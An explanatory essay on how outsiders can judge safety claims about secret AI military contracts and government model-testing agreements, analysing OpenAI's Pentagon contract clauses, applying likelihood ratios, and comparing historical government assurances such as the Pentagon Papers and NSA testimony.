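# Judging AI safety claims when the key documents are secret

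## What is kept secret, and what an outsider can see

AI companies and governments often publicly describe the safety terms of agreements that outsiders cannot read. A company may say that its contract with a military forbids mass domestic surveillance, or an official may say that government scientists test new models before public release, but the contract and the testing rules stay unpublished. Journalists, legislators, customers and most of the company's staff then have to judge these claims from indirect evidence.

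The problem grew in 2025 and 2026, as the US government signed agreements with most of the leading American AI developers. Some are military contracts and others are arrangements for testing models. The government has also worked on rules, also undisclosed, for reviewing models before their release.

### The military contracts

In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since that year) signed contracts for prototype AI systems with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the awards on 14 July, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office said the contracts were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering a single question. The announcement did not mention any uses that the contracts prohibited.

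Most of what outsiders know about the contracts' contents comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. FOIA is the US law that lets anyone request agency records and go to court if an agency withholds them. All four companies had agreed to a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon could give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would report on how their models perform, run simulated scenarios with military staff, and forecast the risks of their own coming models. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out.

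Those later versions led to a public quarrel. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move the companies' models onto its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March, but a federal judge later overturned the designation. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed follow-up agreements, with OpenAI signing on 27 February.

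On 1 May the Pentagon announced a wider round of deals. Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026), listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle, which was added a few hours after the rest. The Pentagon's statement described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", a phrase DW also quoted. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details. Anyone arguing that week about the safety terms of all eight deals was therefore arguing about some terms that were not yet final.

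### Testing agreements and review rules

Government testing of unreleased models began with two memoranda in August 2024, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST's testing unit is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

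These facts are informative, but the announcement gave no results and did not name the models tested. It also said the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit new directives from the commerce secretary, but did not describe what had changed.

The government's review rules are even more obscure. In August 2026, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". If a company says its model passed a government review but the pass mark is unknown, the public learns little more than that a review took place.

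### Why the contracts are hard to find

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 awards are other transaction agreements. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), Senate committee testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, defines these as legally binding agreements other than standard contracts or grants, to which certain procurement laws do not apply. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), they can help the Pentagon attract companies that have never worked with the military, and the parties can tailor them to a project, but oversight of the contractor's costs is weaker.

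They are also often missing from USAspending.gov, the official public record of federal spending, because of a gap in the law. The 2006 act behind the website neither includes other transaction agreements in its list of awards that agencies must report nor excludes them. The White House budget office advised agencies to report each agreement under the type of funding it most resembled, but the Treasury thought that agencies should not report them at all. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023) found over $40 billion of such agreements absent from the site. By the time of Arkin's testimony, the Pentagon's share alone came to $77.5 billion for fiscal years 2021 to 2025.

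GAO found the $77.5 billion in another government database, SAM.gov, so politicians who have called this money "secret spending" overstate the matter a little. But a public award can still go unnoticed. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* described a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with the military's cyberwarfare command that almost nobody had written about. Poulson also complained that readers now need a registered account to look up such records on SAM.gov.

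Congress has since tried to close the gap with the Stop Secret Spending Act, which the president signed on 11 September 2026, according to *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The Treasury must arrange for data on these agreements to flow automatically to USAspending.gov and report each year on what has not been posted and why, according to *Goodlander backed bipartisan bill to crack down on corruption and expose billions*, a summary from the office of Maggie Goodlander, a sponsor of the bill. *Congress demands federal agencies reveal hidden spending deals*, an analysis by the bill tracker QuorumCivic, says that the deadline is three years and that classification may count as a reason for leaving an entry out.

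Even perfect compliance would reveal only amounts and dates, not contract terms. For example, the entry for OpenAI's 2025 agreement in HigherGov, a commercial database built on federal records, shows about $2 million committed, a hundredth of the ceiling in the Pentagon's announcement. It also shows that an amendment moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. It doesn't show whether any amendment changed the permitted uses of the model.

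### Three grounds for secrecy

Classified information is information that the government restricts by law on national security grounds, and disclosing it can be a crime. US officials grade it as confidential, secret or top secret according to the damage they expect from disclosure. The case for classification is strong where a document would show an enemy how a system works or fails. For example, an annex listing which model supports which targeting system, with its known error rates, would help an adversary design decoys. Disclosure has done this kind of harm before. In May 1927 British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to show that their charges against Moscow were true. The Soviet government then moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if the sender uses it properly, and Britain could no longer read them.

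That argument is weaker for a clause that only forbids something. A foreign army can learn little of use from a sentence barring domestic surveillance, although a detailed list of limits might show an adversary what it doesn't need to fear.

Other text is unclassified but still withheld by choice, by contract or under another legal exemption. Negotiators have good reason to keep drafts private, because they speak more freely that way and the public can mistake a draft for the signed contract. There is also good reason to withhold security findings while flaws remain unrepaired. NIST (2025) described how CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues in their systems, after which both companies published accounts of their improvements. Publishing the flaws first would have revealed them to attackers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking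 tools taken from the US National Security Agency. A month later the WannaCry worm used one of them to lock computers in British hospitals, although Microsoft had already issued a repair. Those tools had been classified, but a working attack does the same damage whether or not it is classified. This risk justifies delay better than permanent secrecy, because a flaw is much less dangerous to describe once it has been repaired.

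Commercial confidentiality protects trade secrets, prices and technical details that a company gives the government in confidence. Without it, a developer would have less reason to hand over an unreleased model stripped of its safeguards, and the government would know less. Publishing prices can also hurt the buyers it aims to help. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began to publish what individual firms charged for certain grades of ready-mixed concrete, and average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20% within a year. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded that publication had made it easier for the firms to avoid competing. None of this is a reason to hide a safety clause as such, but a company might still prefer to hide what it conceded to one customer because the next would ask for the same.

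The ground for secrecy matters to outsiders because it determines who could release the text. Only the government can declassify a document, but a company can waive its own commercial confidentiality, and the parties to a private agreement can usually publish it if both consent. More than one ground can apply to the same document. The government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it redacted the added deliverables in the 2025 contracts. A contract for work on classified networks also need not be entirely classified. OpenAI has published some of the wording of its February agreement, and the Pentagon released a redacted version to The Intercept.

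### What reaches the public

Press statements are the first and most plentiful source. The speaker chooses what goes into them, just as a company chooses which excerpts of its own contract to quote, although an excerpt at least shows some of the exact wording. Records released under FOIA are harder for the speaker to shape, but they arrive late and with gaps. Arkin told the Senate that agencies persistently struggle to process requests in the time the law allows. Leaks and mistaken releases can be quicker and more candid, but an outsider may not know whether a page is a draft, a superseded version or the current version. Testimony to Congress is somewhat more credible because a witness who lies risks prosecution. The rest comes from auditors and independent reporters, who often compare one public record with another, as Poulson did.

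Public material can also disappear. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed details of the May 2026 testing agreements from its site within six days of announcing them. The old link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's own website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. The cause may have been a routine site reorganisation, but whatever it was, observers who had saved a copy still had the details.

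Publishing a contract's full text would still not show how the parties have acted under it, and a company that knows the terms may not know what its customer has done. The Intercept recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not tell Bloomberg News whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, because he did not know.

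### Turning evidence into a probability

Evidence this incomplete rarely settles a claim, so it makes sense to judge how probable the claim is. The probability an observer gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

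Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance to a company's claim that its contract bans a certain use, and then meets evidence that is three times likelier if the claim is true. Imagine 200 claims like this one, 100 true and 100 false. If such evidence turns up for 60 of the true claims, it turns up for 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 claims that have the evidence, 60 are true, so the posterior is 75%. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

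posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the example, odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1. An observer who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would reach only 3 to 9, or 25%. Two reasonable people can therefore agree about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the claim because they started with different priors. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 changes neither person's estimate. A press statement promising "responsible" use has a ratio close to 1, because a company would probably issue it whatever the contract contained.

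A judge of such claims is calibrated if the things they believe with 70% confidence turn out to be true about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Good judgement also requires telling true claims from false ones. Someone who knew that 60% of these claims hold up, and answered 60% every time, would be calibrated but couldn't tell which ones were true. Calibration is also hard to measure here, because the truth about secret agreements becomes known years later or never. The best practice material available is therefore older claims whose documents have since become public.

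An observer first writes down the claim precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, because evidence that some safeguards exist is easily mistaken for evidence that the contract bans a particular use. Next, the observer estimates the base rate, which is how often claims of the same kind have turned out true for governments and for companies. Setting the prior from this rate early makes the observer less likely to let one vivid detail of the case decide the judgment.

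The observer next considers the particulars, starting with what the speaker stands to gain and whether the claim is cheap talk or is backed by a costly signal. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the hearer cannot check. A costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome for someone if the claim about them were false. The observer then considers silences and redactions, leaks and forced releases, and any attestation, which is a statement by a third party with access to the secret text that the claim is true. The observer gives each item a likelihood ratio and counts two reports that trace back to the same source as one. If the posterior ends up near the middle, the observer can work out which partial disclosure would move it furthest and ask for that.

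## Writing the claim down exactly

An assurance about a secret contract usually combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company posted on 28 February, the day after it signed, lists three red lines, or uses it won't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The statement also quotes two paragraphs of the contract, describes how OpenAI will run the models, and predicts that the Pentagon won't be able to cross the red lines. These are claims about company policy, contract terms, engineering and future events, and different evidence bears on each.

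The claim that the contract bans mass domestic surveillance is reassuring only if five conditions hold. The executed contract (the version both parties signed) must contain the ban, the ban must cover what an ordinary reader would call mass surveillance, and no other clause may override it. The parties must not have amended the ban since signing, and someone must be able to notice a breach and stop it. An observer who gives each condition an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give all five together only about 33%. If the conditions tend to hold or fail together, the figure is higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

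OpenAI argues that its safeguards come in layers, so if one fails, another may still catch the misuse. Three independent layers that each stop half of all forbidden uses would together stop seven in eight. But layers can share a weakness. If the contract and the software filters both follow the Pentagon's view of what is lawful, and that view is permissive, both would allow uses that a stricter reading would forbid.

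Before anyone can test a proposition, it must also specify whom it binds, what its terms mean, who decides whether someone has broken it, what the remedy is, and how the parties can change it.

### The weapons clause

The published text first allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The limit on weapons is narrower than the red line. The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval.

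A model that proposes targets for an officer to approve in batches arguably does not direct anything independently. The condition about human control matters more, because the clause allows what the red line forbids wherever no rule requires such control. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) went through the paragraph clause by clause in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* and concluded that the limits add nothing significant to "all lawful purposes".

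How much the clause forbids therefore depends on existing policy, chiefly the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security law expert, points out that the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate". The US government has called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. The directive also uses the word "judgment" where the contract uses "control", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never triggers the contract's ban. The contract mentions the directive's requirement for rigorous testing, but a well-tested weapon can still operate without a person in charge.

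A clause that forbids only what is already forbidden still gives OpenAI grounds to object, because it makes a breach of Pentagon policy a breach of contract too. That is much weaker than the red line as stated, unless an unpublished clause goes further. OpenAI has continued to state the broader version. In September 2026, its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three restrictions, and he described them without the conditions.

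### The surveillance clauses

The February text on surveillance required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and several named intelligence authorities. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Almost any real programme has some constraint, such as a date range or a supervisor's approval. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that wording of this kind is "not a complete prohibition" and leaves options open for the company's leaders, as quoted by Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

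A second gap was that the phrase "private information" didn't prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that US authorities may lawfully buy such data, and that using AI to analyse it in bulk could amount to mass surveillance. A contract for all lawful purposes would have permitted this.

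OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, after public criticism. It rules out "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. Another sentence states that the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using commercial personal data. The new wording is broader than the red line in one respect, because it drops the word "mass" and so would cover surveillance of a single person.

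Lawyers disagreed about how much the change achieved. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the change was a significant improvement with respect to surveillance but did not address the weapons problem. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought it was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because it went beyond current law on commercial data. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, which makes his praise for a rival's contract somewhat more credible.

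Carson then read the text as a hostile Pentagon lawyer might. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so analysing purchased records would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search for everyone in Tulsa who visited a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York might not count either. The phrase "the Department understands" is also weaker than "this limitation prohibits".

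The argument from FISA is the weakest of these. The added sentence lists commercially acquired data as one means of the surveillance it prohibits. If surveillance could never involve such data, those words would have no effect, and courts generally avoid reading a contract that way. The argument about single searches is harder to answer, because the published text doesn't define "tracking" or "monitoring".

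The word "intentionally" leaves the most room for exceptions. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argued that without a definition of domestic surveillance, the parties could dispute whether the ban covers information about Americans that emerges from some other task. For example, an analyst might ask the model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages and receive a profile of the suspect's cousin in Ohio, without having set out to watch the cousin. According to Astral Codex Ten, US law similarly bars agencies from seeking Americans' communications in bulk but lets them keep what they obtain incidentally and later search it for a particular person. A ban that included reckless or negligent surveillance would have covered more.

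The Pentagon's willingness to sign is puzzling because it had just punished Anthropic for insisting on similar limits. Bullock and Tech Policy Press have both asked why it signed. The Pentagon may read the new clause narrowly, or its quarrel with Anthropic may have been about something else, but we can't tell which from the wording alone.

### Laws "as they exist today"

The clauses rely so heavily on existing law that it matters whether the contract's limits would change with it. OpenAI wrote that later changes would not loosen the limits, because the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, added on X that "applicable law" was intended to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

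Howard and Versweyveld replied that courts normally read such phrases as referring to the law at the time a party acts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings institutions had contracts that required them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations. The Supreme Court held that the phrase obliged them to obey new laws as they arose. Drafters who want to exclude later changes use a "freezing clause", which states that only the law on a given date counts. The published text has no such clause. It gives a date only for Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023), in a sentence that Howard and Versweyveld read as a description of the directive, not a promise to keep following it.

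They also argued, correctly, that the government can't sign away its power to make new law. That matters less here because their cases mostly concern laws that became stricter than a contract, while critics of OpenAI's deal fear that the Pentagon will loosen its own rules. A customer can promise to meet a higher standard than the law demands. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) says that limits on the government's use of a product depend on the type of agreement and on what the parties negotiate. OpenAI could have asked for an explicit promise to keep following the 2023 directive, but the text it chose to publish doesn't clearly contain one.

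### Who decides, and what happens then

The agreement binds OpenAI and the Pentagon. If the military also used OpenAI's models through another contractor's platform, a separate commercial contract might govern that use. Tillipman argued that tying the agreement's limits to existing legal authorities leaves the Pentagon to interpret them. The Pentagon will usually be the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and often the only one to do so before it happens.

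OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Termination would come only after a breach, and whether OpenAI could use it depends on the type of agreement. In an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later under the Contract Disputes Act. That act doesn't cover other transaction agreements, which give the parties only the remedies they negotiated. OpenAI didn't say which kind it had signed, but the text that The Intercept obtained is an amendment to the 2025 prototype deal, which HigherGov lists as an other transaction agreement. OpenAI's ability to terminate therefore depends on termination and dispute terms that nobody has published. Even a clear right to leave might fail in practice. Tillipman cited a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using its model, the administration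 would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

The parties can also change the text quickly. They signed on a Friday, and OpenAI announced new terms the following Monday. Those terms tightened the limits, but the parties could loosen them just as fast, and neither has promised to tell the public.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's main reply to the lawyers is that they have focused too much on the contract. In a LinkedIn post that Glover quoted, Mulligan argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. OpenAI makes three separate claims: that it deploys only through the cloud, that it keeps full control of its "safety stack" (the filters, monitoring and refusals around a model), and that it has security-cleared staff "in the loop".

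OpenAI uses "cloud-only" to mean that its models run in data centres and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. It says fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment. Astral Codex Ten replied that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. This is true when the drone has a connection, but a weapon that has to work through jamming would need to run the model on board. Cloud-only deployment also doesn't prevent surveillance, because bulk data analysis normally takes place in data centres.

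The amendment the Pentagon released partly supports the claim about staff. The Intercept found a clause in it under which OpenAI will embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. Under that clause, the engineers will help government employees install and use the system, but they aren't assigned to watch for misuse. That role might appear in the "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out entirely.

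The safety stack could matter most, because a filter can stop a use before it happens. In a separate law school paper, Tillipman (2026) suggested that OpenAI's control of the system might restrict the Pentagon more than the terms Anthropic wanted. This depends on whether the stack is allowed to block lawful uses that cross a red line, which OpenAI never quite says in its statement. If it isn't, the stack adds little to "all lawful purposes".

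The evidence on this point is mixed. Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon was willing to let OpenAI refuse whatever requests it wanted, so long as it didn't govern operations through usage policies. But in a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A contract document that both sides call a rejected draft included a request for "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he hoped good models would encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That sounds more like a working relationship than a contractual right to refuse, and OpenAI has published no clause that establishes such a right.

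### Sorting the claims

Once the claims are separated, outsiders can sort them by when evidence might become available. They can already analyze the meaning of the published words, as well as statements about current law, past government practice and other contracts on the public record.

Litigation, a congressional inquiry or a FOIA release may make other points checkable: whether the executed contract contains the wording of 2 March, whether OpenAI's filters may block lawful uses, and what happens after a breach. OpenAI's claim that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, also can't be checked yet, because outsiders can read neither contract in full. thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reported that Anthropic's deployment already had its own filters and embedded engineers.

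Some claims will probably never be checkable from outside. Whether an analyst "intentionally" surveilled someone depends on a state of mind in a classified setting. OpenAI's assurance that the Pentagon "was not planning" mass surveillance has the same problem. One exposed case would refute its claim that misuse "cannot happen", but years of silence would confirm little, because most classified misuse would stay hidden. A speaker can sometimes make such a claim testable by restating it. For example, "nobody intends to spy on Americans" could become "an inspector general reviews the query logs each quarter and has found no searches for Americans", which specifies a person, a record and a result.

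### Testing the speaker

A speaker who gets the claims that can be checked now right has earned some trust on the others. Mulligan made one claim that outsiders could check. When a user on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to ..."

The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* compared that answer with the public record. A declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes how government bodies, including the Pentagon, collect such data. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved. The Pentagon believed it had the authority and used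 it, though one can argue that the lawyers were wrong, particularly about phone location data, which a 2018 Supreme Court decision partly protects.

Mulligan's mistaken reply on social media is weak evidence about what the contract contains. It is better evidence about how far to rely on her descriptions of what existing law prevents, which matters because the February clauses depended on existing law. The 2 March wording did address purchased data, so OpenAI fixed the text even though its official had said there was no problem. Mulligan also told another user that she was not obliged to share contract language.

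The exclusion of intelligence agencies is harder to write down exactly. On 2 March OpenAI said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that agencies like the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services, and that serving them would take a new agreement. Altman said it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which is an easier step. Neither quoted a clause. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the provision was in the contract.

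Poulson pointed out that when OpenAI made the statement about the NSA, it already had a little-noticed $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* gives the contract's purpose as "AI platform training" and its term as 16 October 2025 to 15 October 2026. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, once led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

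This doesn't prove that OpenAI lied. Cyber Command is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency, and the statement can be read as covering only the new agreement. A short entry about training also doesn't show that anyone used OpenAI's models for intelligence work. But many readers would have taken the statement to mean that OpenAI was avoiding the NSA and the parts of the military closest to it, and the company didn't mention that Cyber Command, the NSA's closest military partner, was a customer. Cyber Command also appears to be free to use the new agreement despite the exclusion, since the released amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands. An exact version of the claim would list the excluded organisations and specify whether it covers OpenAI's other contracts.

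The table sets the main public claims beside the text that OpenAI has published.

| Claim | Published text | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No "independently" directing them where a rule "requires human control" | Uses for which no rule requires human control |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "intentional" domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Incidental results and single searches; key terms undefined |
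| Later changes in law won't loosen the limits | "Applicable law", plus one directive cited by date | No explicit freezing clause |
| No use by agencies like the NSA | None; OpenAI reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" it | Which bodies count, and whether other contracts do |
| OpenAI controls its safety stack | None | Whether the stack may block a lawful use |
| OpenAI can terminate after a breach | None | Who decides that a breach occurred, and whether the Pentagon could keep the model |

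## How government claims fared once the documents came out

Outsiders can't yet check most of what OpenAI and the Pentagon have said about their agreement. But officials have made assurances about secret matters for decades, and some of those assurances can now be checked against documents, leaks or later events. An observer looking for a base rate can start with these older claims.

### Claims that disclosure would do harm

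In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in 1950 its chief lawyer swore that it could not release the report "without seriously hampering national security". In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The Court saw a reasonable danger that the report would mention the secret equipment, and thought the widows should have accepted an offer to question the surviving crew. The widows settled for 75% of what the trial court had awarded them.

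In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the Air Force's accident records were no longer classified, and ordered the report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's summary of the families' petition, the report showed that mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew had caused the crash, and that the secret project had nothing to do with it. The families went back to court and alleged fraud.

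The families lost in *Herring v. United States*, where Aldisert (2005) ruled for a federal appeals court that the Air Force's claim had a reasonable, truthful reading. The Air Force had objected to releasing information about "its operation or performance", and "its" could refer to the bomber as well as to the equipment on board. The ruling supports the Air Force less than it seems to, because the families had to show that the sworn statements had no truthful reading at all. Aldisert also noted that the report named the electronics squadron and said the mission needed a plane able to fly at 20,000 feet or more, details that might have interested a Soviet spy. A few lines may therefore have deserved protection in 1950, but a judge who had read the report could have removed them and given the widows the rest.

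The government made a more detailed claim of harm in June 1971, when it tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the Supreme Court that 11 items in the history, which he listed in a sealed brief, would cause "great and irreparable harm". The court allowed publication. Eighteen years later Griswold wrote in *The Washington Post* that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication (Prados, 2011, *The Pentagon Papers*). Griswold had little to gain by disowning his argument, which makes his account more credible. But he had left the government in 1973 and might not have heard about damage that stayed classified.

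The sealed brief is now mostly public, so readers can check its 11 items against the Pentagon Papers. *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence*, from the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification, checks them one by one. The brief warned that the volumes on diplomacy contained insults to allies with troops in Vietnam. In more than 1,000 pages, the released volumes mention Australia five times, South Korea twice and Thailand once, and none of the mentions is insulting. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Papers, had also held those volumes back. The brief also objected to a footnote about the weapons that Moscow could send to Hanoi. When the government published its own edition in September 1971, its censors deleted the footnote in one place and left an identical one in another.

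Sims (1993), in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers*, judged many of the government's concerns about publication plainly inadequate but found substance in a few. Two of the justices who voted for publication also expected it to do some damage. Sims pointed out that the government apparently decided to go to court before anyone had finished a detailed evaluation of the Papers, which would mean that officials asserted the harm before they looked for examples of it.

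Officials can easily overstate the harm that releasing a document would do, because they are rarely punished for wrongly predicting harm but may lose their careers for releasing something dangerous. If a court accepts the prediction, the document stays secret and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Some of these warnings are correct, though, as the decoded Soviet telegrams of 1927 show.

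### Claims that depend on a narrow meaning

On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. According to PolitiFact, Clapper answered "No, sir" and then, when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly". Twelve weeks later *The Guardian* published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order required part of the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

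Clapper gave two explanations. He first told NBC that he had answered in the "most truthful, or least untruthful, manner". Mediaite's *James Clapper Apologizes For NSA Testimony, Upgrades ‘Least Truthful’ Answer To ‘Erroneous’* reported that in a letter dated 21 June he called the answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had thought Wyden was asking about a different programme. The two are hard to reconcile, because someone who picks the least untruthful answer has presumably understood the question. Common Dreams (2013) reprinted a statement in which Wyden said he had sent the question a day ahead and later offered Clapper the chance to amend his answer.

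A plain "yes" from Clapper would have revealed a classified programme, but he could have asked to answer in a closed session. In a letter quoted in The Hill's *Intelligence chief Clapper apologizes for ‘erroneous’ statement to Congress*, he says that his staff admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but that he could correct it publicly only once the government had declassified the programme. Wyden therefore knew that the public answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

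Clapper also told NBC that "collection" had a specific meaning for him. A 1982 Pentagon regulation says that an intelligence agency has "collected" information only once an employee has received it for use. Under that definition, a government database can hold billions of records that have not been "collected". Few people listening to the hearing would have understood the word that way. "Wittingly" leaves much the same gap as "intentionally" in OpenAI's 2 March wording.

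The word "torture" caused a similar problem. After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected al-Qaeda members in secret prisons, where it kept some of them awake for days and subjected some to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. George Tenet, who had run the agency at the time, said on television in 2007, "We don't torture people", according to IVN. The Justice Department had given him legal grounds to say so. In 2002 it advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. It withdrew that opinion in 2004 but continued to approve the methods. Senator Dianne Feinstein, whose committee investigated the programme, later wrote that the CIA had tortured detainees "under any common meaning of the term". VICE News distinguished this personal conclusion from the committee's own.

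An observer can often expose a narrow definition by asking the speaker to restate the claim without the doubtful word. If Clapper had said that the NSA held no records of ordinary Americans' phone calls, he could not have defended the statement as a matter of definition.

### Claims that a secret programme worked

After the Snowden leaks, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, defended two of the exposed programmes together. He told Congress in June 2013 that they had prevented more than 50 terrorist plots, according to *NSA Chief* (2013), a story from the Pentagon's news service. The NSA used one programme to gather Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It used the other to obtain the emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

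On 28 June, Alexander (2013) broke down the 54 cases in *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander*. He said that 42 involved disrupted plots and 12 involved support for terrorism, such as sending money. Thirteen had a link to the United States, and the phone records had contributed to 12 of those. He first said only that the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" in the 54 cases and had often helped to disrupt plots, but a few minutes later he said that they had "defended the nation 54 times".

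In October, Alexander agreed under questioning from Senator Patrick Leahy that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States, as quoted in emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago*. Leahy had read the classified list of phone-records cases and called it unconvincing, according to *Senate Hearing 113-878*.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to the classified files, then examined those 12 cases. In January 2014, seven months after the original claim, it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In one case the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack.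 The FBI might have found him without the records.

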